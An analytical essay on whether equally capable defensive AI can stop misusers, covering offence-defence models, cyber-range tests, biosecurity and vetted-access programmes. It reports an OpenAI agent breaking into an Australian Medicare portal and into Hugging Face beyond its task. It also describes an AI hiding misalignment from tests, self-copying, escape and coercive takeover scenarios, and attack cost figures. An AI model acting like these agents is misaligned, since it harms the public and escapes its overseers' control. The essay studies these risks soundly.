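Here i is the money an actor spends on computing power for training. The function f_h turns money into computing operations, and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance, and improves as researchers find better methods. An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, including for the largest investors.

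Suppose some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and the cost halves every year. A company that spends $1 billion on training has the capability now. A firm with $125 million can reach it in three years, and a group with $1 million in about ten. But three years from now, the big company's $1 billion will buy a model that would cost $8 billion today. The big company therefore reaches each dangerous capability first, and has an even better model by the time others reach it.

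Epoch AI's data show that a developer with Z.ai's budget could surpass the best models of 2023, but not the best models of the day. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its March 2023 version scored 126 on Epoch's capability index. In December 2025, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored 145 after training with about a fifth as many operations, by Epoch's estimate. By April 2026, a closed OpenAI model had reached 159.

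The basic model of Pilz and colleagues assumes that spending stays constant, that better methods reach everyone equally and that people have only the AI models they train themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions increases the leaders' advantage, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and have become more secretive about their methods. If the third is relaxed, a leader can lose its lead immediately by publishing a model's weights, because everyone else can then use the model without paying to train it.

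The leaders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little, and small actors have caught up. A dangerous capability could have a ceiling too. If a model can already give a terrorist a complete and correct recipe for a weapon, a better model adds little. The misuser then only needs a model that reaches the ceiling, and the defenders' ability to cope depends on how hard the weapon is to counter and how many copies of their own models they can run. Pilz and colleagues add that rapidly diminishing returns would have much the same effect.

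The biggest investors might not be the first to develop dangerous capabilities. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model of the same period, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help people make biological weapons. A company with a billion-dollar language model won't automatically have such tools before others do. A developer can also miss a dangerous ability in its own model until the public has access, and then misusers and defenders may discover it at the same time.

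### What defenders can do with a head start

Four to seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws, at least for an organisation with good engineers and early access to the models. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities. It found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025, and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Opus 4.6 is one of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short tasks after four months, so defenders with access to it had time for about eight such two-week searches before an open-weight model of similar skill appeared.

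The pace rose further with a stronger model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the increase to both the model and Mozilla's engineers' better techniques for steering models, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. A defender with the same model but without those techniques would probably have found fewer bugs.

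Defenders lose part of their lead when they publish a patch, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. It did the same for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Anyone who had not yet installed those patches would have been exposed.

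Open-weight models can do this too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, across six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. So defenders may have a head start of months in finding a flaw but much less time to install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes British government advice from December 2026 that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

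Some developers of open models now also briefly delay releasing the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is about as long as the first Firefox exercise took. A delay that long would help a browser maker much more than a hospital that hasn't updated its software in years.

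Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a defence developed at Hugging Face protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

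Since a vaccine may come too late against a biological threat, defenders could instead use the months to make it harder for an attacker to get what they need besides information. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures don't require better AI than the misuser has, so they are useful even if a performance ceiling has removed the defenders' lead. But a government would have to pass rules and get suppliers to follow them within months of learning about the danger, which governments seldom do.

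### Better models and more computers

The contest formula uses a single number for capacity, but a misuser can fall short by having a worse model or less computing power to run it on. The measured lags cover only model quality.

A study by Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks the model can manage. According to The Decoder, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail closed ones by about as long. A misuser with the best open model could therefore manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model can.

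Suppose the lag also halves the worth of each unit of the misuser's AI. In the baseline case, where the misuser has 1 of the world's 1,000 units, the misuser's chance of winning falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. The lag barely affects the result because the misuser was already badly outnumbered.

A change in quantity can have a far larger effect. A misuser with 11 of the 1,000 units, at full quality, has about a 10% chance of winning. With 100 units the chance is about 53%, or about 36% if each unit is worth only half as much. A large misuser with a six-month-old model is therefore much more dangerous than a small one with the latest model.

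More computing power can also make up for some of the lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, it managed 10.5 hours. At the study's rate of progress, models would take about ten months to make that gain, which is longer than the entire open-weight lag. Defenders can raise their budgets too, but a misuser who concentrates on one target may spend more on attacking it than the target spends on protecting itself.

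Open-weight models are cheap enough that a misuser can easily afford many attempts at a task. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. A misuser could therefore make almost 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

More attempts don't help if the model can't do the job. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On a target like that, a misuser one generation behind may have almost no chance however many copies they run, and assuming that a lag only halves each unit's worth greatly overstates their chances. On an easy target, the same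 assumption understates their chances, because the older model works just as well as the new one.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A misuser with a million dollars could pay for almost 6,000 runs at that price. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not buy such runs. The network also had no people or AI responding to alarms, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result shows what a stolen copy of the model, or a future open-weight model that is equally capable, might do to a network where nobody responds to alarms.

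Nobody has measured how the world's usable AI capacity divides between potential misusers and everyone else, but a terrorist group probably has far less than a thousandth of it. Such a group might rent the best model until someone notices, or download one that is about six months old, but it can't run either on anything like the scale of a large technology company. The share available to a group like GTG-1002 is harder to estimate. It used a rented model, and Anthropic could ban its accounts, but if Anthropic is right about its sponsor, the state behind it can train its own models and run them in its own data centres. Whether defenders have equally capable AI then depends on what other states and companies have. Defenders would not have equally capable AI if the misuser were an insider who controlled the best model and most of the computers.

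## Whether equal capability is enough to defend

Misusers with older models and less computing power than the defenders could still win, because attackers and defenders use AI for different jobs. An attacker picks one target and one moment, while defenders have to protect every target all the time. Some kinds of damage also take far fewer resources to cause than to prevent. Both facts raise θ, the attacker's advantage per unit in the contest formula, and a θ of 100 raises the misuser's baseline chance from 1% to about 50%.

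### How the balance shifts as both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance can change with the amount both sides spend. People often describe it as a fixed ratio, as in the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's force to break through at any one point. But extending a wall from half a border to the whole border doubles its cost and makes it far more than twice as useful, because an army can no longer go round it.

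They apply the same idea to software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker spends A units of effort, the defender spends D, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

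The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender missed. If the program has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
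| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The two sides are equally capable in every row, but the outcomes vary widely. At first, more effort helps the attacker, because two parties searching at random seldom find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain to be missed. At nine units of effort, the defender has repaired nine of the ten flaws, but the attacker still has a 90% chance of knowing the remaining one, so an attacker who needs only one way in is hardly worse off than at the start.

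A defender who works much harder than the attacker can still lose. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, the defender finds 900 of them, and a misuser finds ten. The defender has done 90 times as much work, but there is still about a 65% chance that the misuser has found at least one flaw the defender missed.

This model also shows how θ could reach 100. If the defender has found 113 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker needs only about 1.13 units of effort to expect one zero-day, so each unit of attack offsets about 100 units of defence. That figure rises to 250 when the defender has found 500 flaws, and falls to one when the defender has found 999. A single zero-day doesn't give anyone control of a country, so these numbers don't apply directly to a coup. But they suggest that θ depends partly on the defenders' effort, and that a moderate increase in effort on both sides can make the defenders'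 position worse before a large one makes it better.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and effort always pays off at the same rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't alter the basic pattern. The first assumption matters most for capability parity. If attackers and defenders use similar AI, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

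In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) contrasts two possibilities. In one, a superior defensive AI finds a million weaknesses and an inferior attacking AI finds a thousand, but the attacker succeeds if the defender missed any of that thousand. In the other, the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more, so the attacker needs AI at least as good as the defender's. A six-month lead in model quality would protect defenders much better in the second case. The truth may be somewhere in between. When AISI ran several frontier models on its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing, but the models had different strengths.

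More effort eventually favours defenders only if they can cover every route of attack and covering a route blocks it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, and defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, an attack with ten missiles gets one through on average, and an attack with a thousand gets a hundred through. Defenders can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

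### Which side AI helps in software

Defenders of software have some advantages that the model leaves out. They usually have the source code, so they can search it for flaws before releasing the program. They also decide how to arrange their networks and what to monitor. Lohn points out that they can run large AI models on their own computers to search a gigabyte of software, whereas an intruder who scanned that much or sent it out for analysis would risk setting off an alarm. An attacker with an equally good model might therefore be unable to make full use of it inside the victim's network. Many attacks also have several stages, and a mistake at any of them can expose the whole operation.

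Attackers have advantages too. They can look for the hospital with the worst security, wait for a cold night to attack a power grid, or break in first and decide afterwards whether to steal data or shut something down. Defenders also have to test a repair before installing it, because a bad one can do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers and grounded flights. Lohn lists nine arguments for each side and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whom AI will help. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, also expect the balance to differ between applications, but think attackers often start with an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything.

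Barak's case for defence in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is mainly about the long run. Software companies earn money from new features, while a security flaw costs them nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI might also make formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, practical for large programs. Even a small charity could have AI that installs updates and watches its network day and night. Barak allows that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so security could get worse before it improves.

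In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Barak expects defenders to reach the bottom row of the table, where no flaws remain for an attacker to find. Formal verification could get them there for the properties it covers without searching for individual flaws. Otherwise, they must find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, which could be demanding. One of Barak's examples, Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX, is nearly free of bugs, but Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only made corrections since. Few companies would do the same, and Lohn notes that AI may increase the amount of new software that needs protection.

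The long-run case also requires defenders to invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant in practice only if companies actually do so. An attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing, even if heavy spending by both would favour the defender. This is a serious objection for smaller organisations, since the best-defended companies can invest enough to gain the advantage while attackers target everyone else.

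Defensive AI can create weaknesses of its own. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which each unit of defensive AI initially reduces insecurity by more than each unit of attacking AI increases it. But attacking AI also erodes the benefit of existing defences, and a defender with more AI has more to lose. The defender's advantage can therefore shrink as it invests more. In Lohn's example of how this might happen, an attacker manipulates a defensive AI agent that has authority to reconfigure the network, and the agent's changes could then do more harm than good.

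Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate investments. In its model, attacking stops being worthwhile once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair is high enough. A company that uses AI to find flaws ten times as fast, but takes ten times as long to fix them, is therefore no closer to deterring attackers. Barak's argument looks strongest for widely used software whose developer can repair it once and send the fix to everyone, provided that users install the update.

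### Simulated attacks with and without defenders

AISI's cyber ranges show what AI can do to a network that nobody is defending. They are simulated networks in which an attacker has to exploit several vulnerabilities in sequence. The model starts with access to the network, so the exercise leaves out the break-in. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May 2026 for two ranges, Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, which is the 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

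A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in these experiments and expects a bigger token budget would improve the results.

AISI explained in April that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and didn't penalise a model for setting off security alerts, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The same was true of the ranges AISI used for its July comparison of open and closed models. Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra later took over, had stronger defences, but nobody responded to its alarms. These results are good evidence of how capable the attacker's AI is, but they don't measure how much defence is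 needed to stop it.

A misuser can still look for networks that resemble the ranges. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. At the GLM-5.2 price, $46,000 would pay for a run against each of a thousand small organisations, so the attacker would not need to know in advance which ones had nobody monitoring their networks.

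In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attacks on simulated networks, then repeated some of them with defensive AI agents present. The attacking AI achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them.

How well the defence worked varied a good deal. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%, but did not stop it.

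The researchers also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own computers. On the open-source test networks, defence evidently took less capability than attack. The smaller model captured nothing there as an attacker, but as a defender it did as well as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. It finished its first round of security improvements in three to five minutes, compared with four to fifteen for Opus.

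When Alias2-mini defended the company network, by contrast, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system.

These experiments support the idea that comparable AI can protect a network when it is already in place and works properly. They are weaker evidence about networks in general. On the open-source networks, the attacker had only an hour, and one type of defender had full administrative access to every machine. In all the exercises the attacker was assigned a particular network, whereas a real attacker could move on to an easier target. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes alias2-mini or the one that supplied the military and company exercises.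 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier competition in which AI agents both attacked and defended, and neither role had a statistically significant advantage.

### When the damage spreads by itself

Equal capability may protect people less well against biological attack, because a contagious disease keeps spreading without any further effort from the attacker. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that this favours the attacker, since detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach very large numbers of people quickly, and much of the harm may happen before they do. He hopes that new technology will shift the balance towards defenders, but thinks that until then defence must rely mainly on prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

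Suppose 100 people have a new disease, the number of cases doubles every week, and a vaccine takes four weeks to design and sixteen weeks to test, make and distribute. By the time the vaccine reaches people, about 105 million have caught the disease. If AI cuts the design time to almost nothing, the figure is about 6.6 million. The example is invented and leaves out any changes in people's behaviour. AI prevents nearly 94% of the infections, but the outbreak is still a catastrophe. Using a hundred times as much AI would not help further unless it shortened the other sixteen weeks.

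Barak observes that attackers face physical difficulties too, since biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks require people to obtain materials, make a weapon and distribute it unnoticed. He thinks this helps explain why such attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common. Of the four, he considers biological weapons the most likely to depend on information, because many people could get the equipment and materials. AI might therefore help an attacker most with biological weapons, and a performance ceiling there could make the defenders' lead in model quality useless.

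Only one randomised trial seems to have tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. In that trial, reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let about half of the novices use AI models from mid-2025. About four of the roughly 76 people with AI completed the whole series (5.2%), compared with about five of the roughly 76 without it (6.6%).

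The trial gives some reason to doubt that AI at that time could turn a complete beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. It also didn't test trained biologists, who would need less help with practical skills, or the much stronger models of 2026.

Defenders may do better with measures that work against many diseases. Barak recommends earlier detection of viruses, better protective equipment and faster vaccine development, as well as checks on DNA orders. A good mask can protect its wearer against a disease that nobody has identified yet, so a country with enough masks doesn't have to predict which pathogen a terrorist will choose. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, such measures cover many routes of attack at once.

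### Whether one defeat undoes every other defence

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) ask whether aligned AI could defend people against another AI that is capable of taking over the world and is either misaligned or serving a human. They favour the "Swiss cheese" approach, which uses several imperfect layers of defence so that each can stop some of what the others miss. But according to what they call the single domain theorem, the entire defence fails if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and that win is enough for a takeover.

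In one example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless people obey. Strong defences against disinformation or economic sabotage would not stop this attack.

The claim is true by definition, given what "sufficient for takeover" means. The disagreement is about which domains are sufficient. Barten and Martin suggest that making an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon plausibly qualifies. They also rate biology as strongly favouring attack and computer security as moderately favouring it, but call these ratings speculative. Barten acknowledges that they used AI to help write the post.

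The number of layers an attack has to get through matters more than the number that exist. If an attack has to pass five independent layers and each stops half of all attempts, about 3% succeed. If some route avoids four of those layers, 50% succeed. The failure of one layer is much less dangerous when the attacker still has several things left to do, as in Barten and Martin's worked example. An AI called LogiCore-7 hides its misalignment from the developer's tests and begins copying itself across a network, but separate monitoring systems detect unusual traffic and computer use, and people shut it down.

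A biological weapon is also less likely to put a human in control than a misaligned AI. A person who wants to rule needs to survive, and needs other people to stay alive and obey. A misaligned AI can't catch the disease, and if it also had machines to maintain its computers, it might not need living people. The same weapon could therefore give an AI control but only cause a disaster if a human used it. This is a reason to worry more about misaligned AI than about human misusers, though only once machines can do the necessary work.

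A human misuser might try to gain power by threatening an attack instead. To hold power that way, the misuser would have to keep the threat credible for years while defenders searched for the weapon and prepared for its use. Nuclear-armed states have been able to threaten millions of people for decades, but they have not been able to make everyone else obey. A small group with a dangerous pathogen might extract money or a concession, but it is much harder to see how it would come to govern.

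Barten and Martin write that attackers have another advantage because they can break the law. They can steal computing power and pay helpers with stolen money, while lawful defenders need permission to enter someone else's network. Defenders have lawful access to money, staff and official help, but these are useful mainly against attacks that take some time, and they do little once an attack has succeeded.

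### Causing mass harm and keeping control

A misuser may need only one successful attack to cause mass harm, but to gain lasting control they must defeat the people who could resist and then keep defeating anyone who tries to remove them. Attack can therefore be easy enough relative to defence to allow mass harm but not lasting control.

When attack is easier than defence, power is also harder to keep, because a successful usurper must then defend it against opponents who have the attacker's advantage. Suppose θ is 100 and a usurper has gained 900 of the world's 1,000 units of AI capacity. If opponents attack with the remaining 100 units, the contest formula gives them about a 92% chance of overthrowing the usurper, even if the usurper uses all 900 units in defence. If the opponents have only one unit left, their chance falls to about 9% per attempt.

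A usurper in such a world would have to take AI away from almost everyone else, or find defences that worked much better than those they had just defeated. A terrorist group with downloaded models has no obvious way to do either, but someone who already controlled the largest data centres and had the police on their side might manage it.

An attack that kills many people could still help somebody take power. Lohn describes how AI might allow simultaneous attacks on a police station, a dam, a power grid and a fire department. If those attacks delayed the response to a coup, they would lower the mobilised share w while the coup was under way. But the plotters would also need soldiers, officials or some other means of taking over during the delay, and most terrorists have none of these.

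If a million deaths count as a catastrophe, biological attack is therefore a serious exception to the claim that equally capable defenders would probably win, and badly protected computer systems may be another. These exceptions matter much less if only the permanent loss of human control counts, as long as the misuser doesn't start with most of the world's AI.

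## Whether defenders would act in time

Defenders may have AI that could stop an attack but use it too late to prevent the damage. In the contest formula, delay lowers w, the share of their AI that defenders mobilise. The misuser's chance of success is about 1% in the baseline case, where defenders mobilise a tenth of their AI. It rises to about 9% if they mobilise only a hundredth and falls to 0.1% if they mobilise all of it.

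Timing has a large effect on w. Suppose 1% of the defenders' AI is always on guard and the rest joins in 30 days after an attack begins. If w is the average share at work during the attack, the misuser's chance depends on how long the attack takes:

| Length of the attack | w | Misuser's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 0.01 | 9% |
| 33 days | 0.1 | 1% |
| 60 days | about 0.5 | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but any attack that ends before the main response starts will face only the defences that were already running. Taking an average also overstates how much the defenders can do, because help that arrives on day 31 is of little use to a government if the plotters arrested its ministers on day one.

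### Noticing an attack and finding its source

To deal with an attack, defenders have to notice it, work out who is behind it, decide what to do, get the authority to do it, act, and repair the damage. AI can speed up most of these steps, but people can still delay any of them. If criminals use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network on a Friday night, the hospital's own AI may detect the intruder in seconds, but someone on duty still has to read the alert. The police don't know at first whether they are dealing with a gang, a foreign state or an AI company's runaway agent, and they have no jurisdiction over any server the attackers use in another country. Managers hesitate to shut down systems that patients depend on, and the software's maker wants to test its repair before releasing it.

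A breach in Australia shows how long the first steps of a response can take. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal because it had failed to get non-public data from a government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

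| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber-security bodies know | 92 |

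OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company then waited four weeks to tell anyone in Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

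The case had no human misuser, so it is evidence only about delay. The delay may also have been longer than it would be in a serious attack. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, so nobody who knew about the breach had much reason to hurry, whereas everyone would notice a power cut within minutes. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, and a misuser would not send such an email. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which might have prevented most of the four-week delay but would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

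Finding out who is responsible can take longer than noticing the attack. Anthropic needed ten days to trace the GTG-1002 campaign, even though the attackers were using its own model and it could read their requests. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no company has a record of the requests. Investigators can use AI to compare the attacker's methods with earlier cases, but a careful attacker can imitate someone else. A government that suspects a foreign state will want to be fairly sure before it retaliates, because a mistake could start a war.

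### Deciding how far to trust defensive AI

Even when the facts are clear, officials may be reluctant to let an AI system respond. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) considers whether good AGIs could protect the world from AGIs that nobody controls. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, good AGIs would often fail because attack is easier than defence, people don't trust even good AGIs, defenders lack resources, and defenders need to prevent bad AGIs from arising at all.

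Lack of trust would also slow a response to human misusers. An agency that doubts its AI will have a person check every recommendation, so a system that could respond in seconds can act only as fast as that person can read. Checking is sensible, given that OpenAI's own agents have broken into Hugging Face and Medicare. But distrust should be a somewhat smaller problem when the attacker is human, because a terrorist attack wouldn't give the agency a new reason to doubt its AI, whereas an attack by a misaligned model would raise doubts about every similar model.

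Defenders' lack of resources matters less against most human misusers. A terrorist group has far less AI than the states opposing it, though it may have more than the hospital it attacks. Preventing misuse, by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them, is as important as preventing misalignment. Attack also has an advantage over defence in both cases.

People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, deploy friendly AGIs that humans can't correct, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. These remedies are drastic, and according to the paper's abstract, all of them are unlikely to happen. An AI that nobody can correct would not have to wait for approval, but nobody could stop it if it misidentified an attacker.

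### What the law allows

An attacker can also move faster because it ignores the law. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI that obeys its users is bound by the same laws as those users. They describe five kinds of organisation that could run such an AI, each with different powers.

| Body | What it could do | Where it might have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | At the edge of its clients' servers |
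| Police | Act more widely than a company | At the border, and until someone breaks a law |
| Army | Act against foreign attackers under the law of war | Usually at action against the state's own citizens |
| Security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Where discovery could lead to conflict |
| Sovereign (an AI that runs the state or closely advises its leader) | Anything the constitution allows | Where the public or elected leaders would not accept it |

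These limits cause the most delay when several apply to the same attack. If an attacker controls machines in three countries, a security company can protect its client but can't break into those machines. The police can seize the ones in their own country but must ask foreign police to deal with the others. The army might be able to disable the foreign machines within minutes, but a host country could treat that as an act of war. During these delays, the attacker can move to machines in a fourth country.

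Barten and Martin cite no statutes, and legal powers vary between countries. Governments can change the law, but looser rules for defensive AI could threaten citizens. Barten and Martin also expect such rules to be hard to pass unless the public understands the danger.

Defenders have advantages that partly make up for this. Besides money, staff and official help, Barten and Martin mention communication channels and public credibility. Many of the useful advantages come from ownership. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002 without a court order because the accounts were on its own service. Mozilla can lawfully send a fix to hundreds of millions of browsers, whereas an attacker would have to break into Mozilla to reach them the same way. Public credibility matters when defenders need people to do things like stay at home during an epidemic or ignore forged orders during a coup.

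The law can make a human misuser harder to stop than a misaligned AI. If an AI escapes its owner's control, the owner will usually want defenders to shut it down and can give them permission. A misuser who runs a model on their own computers will refuse permission, and Barten and Martin think perhaps only the police could then act, and only against something illegal. Most misuse is clearly illegal, since hacking a power grid and preparing a biological weapon are crimes almost everywhere, but the police would find it much harder to identify a crime if someone took power through persuasion and lawful purchases.

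### Which defenders can use the strongest tools

An organisation with authority to act still needs AI that will do the work. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most security work, because a request to test a hospital's network could come from the hospital or from an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company merged Glasswing in October with a wider programme that gives vetted defenders three levels of access.

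The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. Applicants can be security teams, small security firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software, or researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks, and only organisations qualify. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each one.

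Anthropic tested the effect of the access levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that with an ordinary customer's access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards interrupted the other 46. With Red Team Access, 34 succeeded.

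These were attacks, which Defense Access is not meant to permit, so the low score doesn't show that the model is poor at defence. Even the public models review code, search a customer's own source code for flaws and repair known ones. But a defender with hundreds of possible flaws may want to attack its own network to find out which ones matter most, which requires the higher level of access.

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, raises the same problem. It has a defensive level, Daybreak Blue, and a higher level, Daybreak Red. On 5 November, OpenAI released its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of building attacks on known flaws, while OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all of them under its Blue settings, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6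 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The complaint is reasonable, but defenders can download the same open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. The restrictions also keep the strongest tools from most would-be misusers. The defenders whom the restrictions harm most are those with neither approval nor the staff to set up an open-weight model. These are often small organisations.

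Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days, while a Red Team Access review may take a few weeks. A hospital that first applies during an attack will probably get its answer too late, so w depends much more on the organisations that already have access.

Some large defenders are well prepared. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber-security agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the company's users. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 of the 100-million-token simulated attacks that AISI runs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits to widen access. The credits pay for use of the models, but a town council also needs someone who can act on the results.

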